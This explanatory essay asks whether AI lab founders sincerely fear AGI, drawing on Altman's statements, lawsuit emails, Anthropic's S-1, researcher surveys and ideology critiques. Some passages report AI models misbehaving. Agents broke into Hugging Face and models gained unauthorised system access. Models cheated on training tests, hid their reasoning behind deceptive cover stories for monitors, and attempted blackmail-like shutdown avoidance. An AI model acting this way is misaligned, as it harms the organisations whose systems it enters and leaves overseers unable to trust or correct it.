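Lovely attributes the change mainly to new pressures. As OpenAI grew, its founders had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators, and fear of regulation was probably the strongest pressure. A chief executive who is fighting a safety bill has a good reason not to mention extinction. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Lovely describes as the first real attempt to impose binding safety rules on such systems.

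Altman could also have changed his mind because AI turned out differently from what people had feared. In 2015 many imagined a machine that pursued a single goal without regard for anything else, but by 2023 the most capable AI was a chatbot that mostly did what users asked. Lovely accepts that this might have influenced Altman but thinks it would be a grave mistake to find it reassuring, because a chatbot's behavior is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

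A harsher explanation is that Altman is an opportunist who tells each audience what will help him at the time. The directors who removed him in November 2023 said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within a week. If he is an opportunist, he should say different things to different people in the same month. The little that is public from 2015 does not show him doing this. He treated AI as a serious danger in both his February blog post and his May email to Musk. However, Musk was already famous for fearing AI, so an opportunist would have written him the same email.

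All three explanations have to account for the events of 2026. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out serious cybersecurity risks, and Altman invoked the company's old promise to act if capabilities got ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic, usually the more cautious company in public, had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting the most dangerous abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time.

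In November Altman described his chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". The proposal uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as its yardstick. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The choice of yardstick also matters for judging motives, since a lab could propose a limit that happened to suit its own models.

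Altman grew more alarmed in 2026, even though OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its listing documents that June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If incentives simply made him quieter as his company grew, he should have been at his quietest that year. A critic could reply that the incentives had reversed, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and nobody would have believed a calm Altman in August. This is plausible, but incentives explain little if they can account for both calm and alarm.

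The break-in was also new evidence of danger, and the tone changed within weeks of it. Events in AI probably explain at least part of Altman's alarm in 2026, but the fight over regulation seems to better explain his silence about extinction in 2024.

### Emails, a diary and a presentation

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a good deal of private writing. These documents are more useful than a verdict for judging whether any of OpenAI's leaders feared AGI, because the legal dispute was over whether they had broken their promises to keep OpenAI a charity.

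In a February 2016 email about researchers' pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news for the world, and that OpenAI would "get whipped" without the best people. It is hard to tell fear from rivalry in this email, because someone who believes a competitor would misuse AGI will see beating that competitor as a way to make the world safer, and will also enjoy winning.

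In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He objected to Musk's demand for control and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They had worked with Altman in private for nearly two years, but they did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and Sutskever asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

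Brockman's motives look mixed as well. In a diary entry from the same year, which also came out through the case, he asked what would get him to a billion dollars. He wasn't writing his diary to impress investors, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than any email. He may still have believed in AGI's power, since few other beliefs would have made it seem reasonable to expect a billion dollars from a research charity.

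The New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman includes another account of Brockman that year. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to the passage Alexander quotes, Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One idea was to build a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

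If Hedley remembers the meeting correctly, it is strong evidence that at least one founder cared a lot about money and winning. But it does not fit the idea that founders used fear to raise money or win. Brockman had just heard a detailed warning of catastrophe, and in Hedley's account he treated it as a distraction from raising money. Someone who saw such warnings as a way to attract investors should have been pleased with the presentation. However, Hedley was describing events from about nine years earlier and had worked for Amodei, whose faction usually lost to Brockman's, according to Alexander.

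Not everyone who believes in AGI's power is afraid of it in private. Lovely reports that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, thinks AI could kill everyone and does not seem to mind. Several sources say Page has dismissed efforts to prevent that outcome as "speciesist" and called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution. On the strategic account, someone with his beliefs and his huge financial interest in AI might be expected to warn the public loudly.

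### What employees say about their bosses

Around the end of 2023, Lovely asked an employee of one AI lab whether the major founders took extinction seriously. The employee claimed to have discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and did not think that hype or regulatory capture motivated them much. "Usually it's quite a genuine concern", the employee wrote. "Usually" allows for exceptions, but the employee did not name any. Employees may also prefer to think well of the people they work for.

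Staff have been more skeptical that that concern affects decisions. In March 2024, long before either company was preparing to sell shares, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government in which workers at leading labs expressed significant worries about safety. In September 2026, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that companies continue to build AI that frightens them because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

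The largest set of private accounts appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

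Their reasons were specific. Labs train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by going around safety measures. The labs have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people checking it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

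The sources were probably not trying to advertise their companies, even though the story tells investors that both have astonishing products in reserve. They also said that the companies might never be able to sell those products, and that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

This criticism also conflicts with Jacob Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private than in public. Both accounts could be accurate if they concern different executives, or if a frightened executive can still underestimate the problem. The anonymous sources may also have hoped to put pressure on their bosses. The companies did not deny the danger in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and pointed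 to a recent delay in training.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the listing document that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, has been public since 26 October 2026. OpenAI's draft remains confidential, and Brockman expects the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare how the two companies describe catastrophe to investors.

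Companies risk lawsuits over a misleading prospectus largely because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over an untrue statement of an important fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a statement of opinion can count as untrue if the company does not hold it. An S-1 is therefore one of the few places where a company could be sued for insincerity alone.

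Anthropic's filing contains about 94 pages of risks. That section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the filing's sentence about humanity in full. The sentence begins with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" before saying that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers do not take appropriate precautions.

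In that sentence, the company does not say whether it shares the concerns or how likely the catastrophe is. Taken literally, the first part is true if anyone had raised concerns, and Evan Hubinger had done so in front of millions of people the month before. Anthropic took almost no legal risk in making this claim, so it is poor evidence of what the founders believe.

Anthropic is much bolder about AI's power. It writes "We believe" before predicting that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The company presents AI's power as its own belief and the danger as a concern that people have raised, and it does so in the document where insincerity carries the most legal risk. Courts give companies some latitude for vague optimism, but the document is still better evidence for belief in AGI's power than for fear of it.

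Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions that risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company. If this reading is right, it counts against the view that fear sells shares, because Anthropic wrote the filing to sell shares and seems to have judged that investors wanted to hear less about the danger.

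Anthropic's specific admissions are more informative than its general warning, because outsiders could prove some of them false. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down. According to Nolan, it also warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

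Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. These commitments will make it hard for the company to stop selling. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, the process that many people who fear superintelligence fear most. Anthropic says it needs this to avoid losing to its rivals.

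Anthropic's seven co-founders will also together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The special share pays its holders nothing, so its value to them is the control it gives. They might want that control because they believe they would be more careful than anyone else, or simply because they like being in charge.

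Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so someone who stands to lose their job or life to AI but owns no stock cannot sue under it.

### Plans, audiences and chosen quotations

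An early statement is better evidence of what a founder believed if he was not yet planning a company. Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, and by May he was emailing Musk about starting a rival to Google, so he may already have had something of the kind in mind in February. Legg wrote his thesis two years before co-founding DeepMind, and Amodei spoke with MIRI more than seven years before co-founding Anthropic. But that conversation, the earliest of Amodei's statements, is also the one in which he was least worried.

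Private messages are also written for an audience. Many of the most quoted OpenAI emails went to Musk, who was paying for much of the organisation and had already said publicly that he feared AI, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to sound frightened of AGI and more frightened of Google. Brockman's diary has less of this problem, but it is about his ambitions rather than his opinion of the risk. Even the MIRI conversation was recorded, and the participants edited it for publication, dropping a couple of points from the summary because they could not agree on the wording.

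Somebody also chooses which statements to quote. A founder who talks about AI 100 times a year for ten years makes 1,000 statements. If 3 percent of them sound terrified and another 3 percent sound greedy, there are 30 of each, and six are enough for an article. Alexander searched Amodei's history for early signs of fear, Musk's lawyers searched Brockman's diary for signs of greed, and both found some. Nobody searches the old blog posts of people who worried about superintelligence in 2008 but never founded an AI company.

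It would be fairer to choose a period in advance, such as the year before OpenAI's announcement, and read every message a founder sent during it. The founders presumably still have most of those messages, but the public has only the ones that somebody wanted a judge or a reader to see.

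## What do those who build AGI and those who warn about it share?

The founders' letters and diaries cover only a few people, but an explanation of why people warn about AI should apply more widely. If belief in AGI's power leads people both to build it and to warn about it, then those who expect powerful AI soon should fear it more than those who don't. This should hold equally for professors with no shares in AI companies and founders with billions of dollars' worth. Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about when they expect such AI and how dangerous it might be, but hardly anyone has published a comparison of the two sets of answers.

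### What researchers told the surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run several surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about 15 percent of those invited. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

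In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance. Most groups of researchers responded to the survey at similar rates, which is only partly reassuring because nobody knows how worried the people who ignored the invitation were. Who answers can make a large difference. When people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University answered a slightly different version of the extinction question, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent.

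AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Scott Alexander cites this survey, in which over half the respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

Critics object to the questions as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking researchers to estimate the chance of extinction promotes the idea. It also points to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become increasingly preoccupied with AI. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. These results show that the exact wording made little difference, but not what researchers would have said if nobody had mentioned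 extinction.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, partly to find out whether technology companies' priorities matched researchers' opinions. One question was "What worries you most about AI?" The team's article about the replies, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". The two surveys are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about fake news, which is already here.

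The London survey also suggests that believing in AGI doesn't make most people gloomy. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51 percent of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, but only 9 percent thought AI's risks outnumbered its benefits. So at least 42 percent thought AGI was inevitable and did not think the risks outnumbered the benefits. The team collected these answers in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length appeared.

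### Whether nearer dates go with greater fear

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 13 years earlier, 2047. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years, though it should have risen if expecting such machines sooner makes people more afraid of them.

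The lack of a deadline in the question could explain this. Suppose two researchers both think that AGI, once built, has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2080. Both would put the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe at about 20 percent. If asked about a catastrophe by 2040, the first would still say about 20 percent and the second close to zero. Adding a deadline would therefore produce a strong relationship between how soon people expect AGI and how much they fear it, but much of that relationship would arise simply because AGI can't cause a catastrophe before it exists.

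The expected date is also hard to measure. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 when asked about machines doing every task, but 2116 when asked about fully automating every occupation, even though occupations are presumably made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a well-documented weakness of expert surveys. If wording can shift researchers' dates by decades, any real link between dates and fears will look weaker than it is.

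The most direct comparison comes from a much smaller survey. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked attendees when they expected AGI and how likely they thought extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, and the median risk was 25 percent. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks (the correlation between date and risk was −0.25).

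The correlation is in the direction the common-cause account predicts, but it is weak. Differences in dates would account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates, and if there were no relationship, a sample of 59 would still produce a correlation this strong about one time in 18. A stronger correlation would have been surprising in this group. People who thought AGI was a fantasy were unlikely to be at the summit, and nobody gave a date later than 2045, so everyone expected AGI at least half a century before the deadline in the risk question.

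The difference is larger between the summit and the conference researchers. The summit's median date is 14 years earlier than the 2023 researchers' and its median risk estimate is five times as high, though the definitions and the years differ. The high risk estimates are unsurprising because the organisers were gathering people who take existential risk seriously. The early dates are more interesting, because a person could in principle devote a career to AGI while expecting it in 2090, but few seem to. This pattern would appear if expecting AGI soon causes fear, but also if people pick up both the expectation and the fear from a community they join.

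### Inside the labs and outside them

The account also predicts that fear depends on belief in AGI's power rather than on having a stake in a lab. Testing this requires comparing people inside and outside the labs who expect the same things from AI, and they are hard to find because the two groups' expectations differ so much.

Experts in general seem to expect AGI much later than the labs' founders do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May round of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times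 the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 percent by the 25 percent, which is only roughly valid for medians, gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039. In the earlier model of Ada and her three acquaintances, nobody with so low an estimate would both found a lab and warn the public.

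The panel also scored AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts averaged 8.06 and the public 7.25. Yet the experts were more optimistic, with about 58 percent expecting AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

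So belief in AI's power goes with hope here, which is half of what the account predicts. The institute's summary has no question about extinction, so it can't show whether the experts who expected the most from AI also feared it the most. The public's pessimism complicates this, because people can evidently dislike AI without thinking it will be especially powerful. They may be afraid of different things. Two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which it could do without being superintelligent.

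*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to measuring both belief and fear. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
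|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI and also the most worried, which fits the common-cause account. People in industry were, if anything, less worried about catastrophe than academics, which counts against the view that working for an AI company makes people talk about catastrophe.

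The groups are tiny. The published averages exactly match groups of seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry, so the gap between industry and academics could easily be chance. "Industry" means any company that uses machine learning, not just frontier labs. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

Field did ask about AGI "timelines", but in the sense of when respondents thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it. Those who wanted it soon tended to think the danger was overstated, but this finding doesn't supply the missing comparison.

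The strongest links in Field's data connected people's views on whether catastrophic risks are overstated with whether they expected AIs to have goals of their own and whether they thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. The belief that existing methods can produce AGI was not among the most strongly connected. This suggests that worried and unworried people differ less in how soon they expect AGI than in whether they think anyone could control it. The common-cause account depends on both beliefs, but its defenders talk mostly about AGI's power.

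Only one of these studies concentrates on people who have worked at the frontier labs. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, and nine were academics. The interviews asked about AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understand or control it. Twenty researchers counted this among the most severe and urgent risks.

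The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such AI, while academics more often saw large obstacles. The people who were not very worried were also largely academics. Belief and fear therefore went together across institutions, as the common-cause account predicts, but they also went together with being paid by a lab. The four people who had left the labs could have helped to separate the effect of belief from the effect of employment, since they had seen the technology and no longer worked for the companies. However, their views on the path were mixed, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

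The researchers gave several explanations for the divide. One who had left a lab said that people inside remember old arguments that progress would stop, and have watched them fail. Others said that "deep believers" in academia tend to leave for the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks seeming a crackpot. If that is common, some academics may be more worried than they admit.

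The headline results of the large surveys don't compare people at frontier labs with outsiders who expect AGI by the same date. This gap could perhaps be filled with little work. AI Impacts has published open-source code with a reanalysis of its 2023 survey, and anyone with the individual answers could check whether respondents who expected AGI sooner also gave higher estimates of risk, looking at academics and industry researchers separately.

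### Five people as checks

Individuals can't replace that comparison, but some of them hold the belief without the stake, or the stake without the fear.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best case for the common-cause account. When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. He began warning the public at the same time. Yoshua Bengio also cut his estimate for superhuman AI in 2023, to between five and 20 years, and became one of the most prominent people warning about it. Each man can be compared with his earlier self, because his profession and temperament stayed much the same while his expected date changed.

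Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013, and Bengio co-founded a start-up that a software firm later acquired. But neither was running a frontier lab when he began warning about AI. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI. It benefits when people worry about AI, but his warnings began two years before he founded it.

People who warn about AGI give risk estimates close to those of lab leaders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published figures of 20 percent for Bengio, 10 to 20 for Hinton, 10 to 25 for Dario Amodei and 10 to 30 for Elon Musk. The two lab leaders' figures are not clearly higher, as they should be if owning a lab made people exaggerate. This is weak evidence, because such lists mix answers to different questions. For example, the same list gives a figure of 46 percent for Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety at OpenAI. That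 was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by whatever means, within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was about half as high.

Christiano's warning, too, has since become more urgent as the expected date has come closer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term".

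The people who don't warn are harder for the account.

| Person | Expects very capable AI fairly soon? | Position | Warns of extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes, since 2023 | Retired from Google | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, since 2023 | Professor, runs a nonprofit | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Perhaps, but not from today's language models | Runs an AI company | No |
| Jensen Huang | Yes, on a loose definition | Runs Nvidia | No |
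| Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Runs Meta | No |

LeCun also thinks machines will reach human-level intelligence, though he has said for years that language models never will and that it will take other methods. In 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade. He differs from Hinton and Bengio mainly over control. He proposes designing AI around fixed objectives and guardrails that it cannot escape, and he thinks engineers will achieve this in much the same way they made jet engines reliable. His risk estimate on the same list is below 0.01 percent.

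Huang said in 2024 that AI might pass every human test within five years, and he was willing to call that AGI, but he dismisses talk of doom. Passing tests is easier than running a company or inventing a weapon. A person could expect AI to pass every test and still regard it as an excellent tool, so Huang may not believe in AGI's power in the relevant sense.

Zuckerberg is the most awkward case because he wants to build superintelligence and seems to expect it soon, but does not warn that it could kill everyone. In a July 2025 letter he wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", and Meta set up a laboratory with superintelligence in its name. He acknowledged in the letter that the technology would raise new safety concerns, then moved quickly to how it would help people pursue their own goals.

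Defenders of the common-cause account can say that Zuckerberg, like LeCun, thinks people will be able to control AI. But if they assume that everyone who warns holds the belief in AGI's power, and that everyone who builds without warning lacks some other belief, no founder could count against the account. The reply is fair for LeCun, because he has explained at length why he expects control to be manageable. Zuckerberg has published no comparable argument, so his silence might come from confidence, lack of interest or having a very large company to protect. His case gives little support to the strategic account either, since he competes for the same engineers, investors and headlines as the people who warn, yet he doesn't warn.

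### A movement instead of a judgement

Some critics agree that building AGI and warning about it have a common cause, but think that cause is ideology rather than a judgement about technology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a family of ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve the human species with technology, and longtermists hold that our actions matter most for their effects on people in the very distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics, and think they share a vision of a future in which superintelligence brings either utopia or extinction.

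On this view, those who want to hurry towards AGI and those who are terrified of it belong to one movement and disagree about tactics. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test whether a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, and such a system has none. They prefer narrow systems built for defined tasks. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has worked in AI for years, also uses ideology to explain the industry's contradictions.

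The journalist Karen Hao found believers in AGI in both camps, which she calls boomers and doomers, while reporting *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on interviews with some 260 people. She describes their shared belief as close to religious. Some interviewees were visibly frightened when they talked about extinction. In an article for *The Atlantic*, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human aims and burned it at a retreat for the company's leaders.

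Investors weren't invited, so the fear probably wasn't invented for them. But burning an effigy doesn't show whether the danger it represents is real.

### Who knew whom

Gebru and Torres are right that the early labs and the early safety circles were closely connected. In 2008 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, gave Shane Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. Two years later, Legg and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, who was helping to fund the institute, at its annual summit. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* has reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major backer. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

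Sam Altman's early posts on superhuman AI come from the same circle. He thanks Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts, and all three had been at the 2013 meeting between Amodei and MIRI. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning people about AGI, yet in 2023 Altman credited him with helping DeepMind to get funded and wrote that he "was critical in the decision to start openai".

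Money and family also connected people building AGI with people warning about it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, was the largest investor in its second. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

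These ties weaken one argument for the common-cause account. In their early statements, Legg, Altman and Amodei appear to have reached similar conclusions independently, before they had much to gain. If they were reading the same essays and one another's drafts, the statements are closer to one shared opinion than to three independent ones. The ties also show that the safety movement helped create the labs, whether or not it was right about AGI.

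The social ties between those who build AGI and those who warn about it don't show that their shared belief in its power was wrong. Volcanologists also know one another, train one another's students, compete for the same grants and sometimes marry, and that is no reason to doubt that volcanoes erupt. Anyone who thought in 2010 that AGI might arrive within a few decades had very few people to discuss it with, so those who agreed were bound to meet, whether or not they were right.

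The two explanations can both be true. Perhaps a movement spread the belief, and the belief then led people to build and to warn. Legg has said that his forecast goes back to a book by Ray Kurzweil, a hero of the singularitarians, but much of that book is about the falling price of computing power, which anyone can check. The explanations differ only in what they predict when the movement is absent or the evidence changes.

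### What would tell them apart

If the belief is mainly a judgement about technology, people with no ties to the movement should sometimes reach it too. Hinton and Bengio are the strongest examples, since they spent decades working on neural networks outside the safety circles. Christiano doesn't count because he was at the centre of those circles for years. The idea is also older than the movement. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably outstrip us before long, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

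A judgement should also change with the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about AI's likely impact twice, nine months apart. The AI experts' average rose by 0.20 points on the ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from a lower starting point. Superforecasters were chosen for their forecasting records, not their opinion of AGI, so it is hard to explain by ideology alone why their average rose most. But the figures only concern how powerful AI will be, and movement ideas might still explain why some people fear it.

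If people get their belief in AGI's power from an ideology, they should tend to hold its other doctrines too. One doctrine common in these circles is that future AIs might have welfare that people ought to care about. Field found that 57 percent of respondents agreed with this opinion and that it had little connection with the others in the survey. The seven safety researchers agreed with it much more strongly than the academics did, though, so these beliefs may go together in the small group where Gebru and Torres would look for them.

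Field found that only 15 percent of people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought that we could always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field suspects that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments. A critic could reply that people learn a movement's jargon and its fears together, by rote.

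Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading apparently doesn't inform or persuade many experts. More likely, people who already lean towards the idea seek out the literature, or changing someone's mind takes years and the influence of friends.

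Regional differences in opinion give some support to the idea that belief in AGI comes from a movement. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly dismiss runaway self-improvement, and that Chinese AI companies just want to make some money. European researchers described a similar distance from Silicon Valley. If everyone were judging the same evidence, opinion should vary less by city, although the labs in San Francisco have some evidence that others lack.

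The companies fit the movement explanation less well. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had ties to the safety circles, and all three companies have had leaders who warned of extinction. But Zuckerberg has long known some of the people who funded those circles, and he is building AGI without giving such warnings. Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor and sat on its board for many years. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg, became Open Philanthropy's main funder. Knowing the movement's funders is evidently not enough to make someone afraid, though Zuckerberg may have known the funders better than the movement's ideas. Hinton and Bengio became afraid without coming from the safety circles, and a serious test of the explanation would need many more people like them.

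In Field's survey, a third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. A researcher could ask a few hundred such people when they expect AGI and what they think would happen next. If those who expect it soonest are also the most frightened, their fear is unlikely to come from a movement whose central idea they don't know.

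## What have people given up in order to warn, and what does it show?

Some people have given up money, jobs or time while warning about AI. Such sacrifices are harder to fake than the opinions recorded in survey answers and old emails.

The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive applicants will be, but they can see how long each one spent in school. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is easier for the more productive workers, so each year costs them half a unit and the others a full unit.

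Suppose employers pay 2 units to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 unit to everyone else. The schooling costs the better workers 0.75, so they enrol to gain the extra 1. It costs the others 1.5, so they don't. Employers can then tell the two groups apart even though the schooling was useless. Any requirement between one and two years has the same effect. Employers would learn nothing from a shorter requirement, which everybody would meet, or a longer one, which nobody would.

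Schooling is informative in this example because it is harder for one group than for the other. If both groups would make the same sacrifice, an observer can't use it to tell them apart, however large it is.

The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. Suppose a researcher has to give up $1 million in shares to criticise a lab freely, and the attention would bring in $200,000 in speaking fees and job offers. Someone who doesn't believe the warning would lose $800,000 by giving it, and so keeps quiet. Someone who does believe it may think that warning people is worth more than that. If the attention were worth $1.2 million, both would speak, and the sacrifice would show nothing about belief, although a newspaper could still report that the researcher gave up $1 million.

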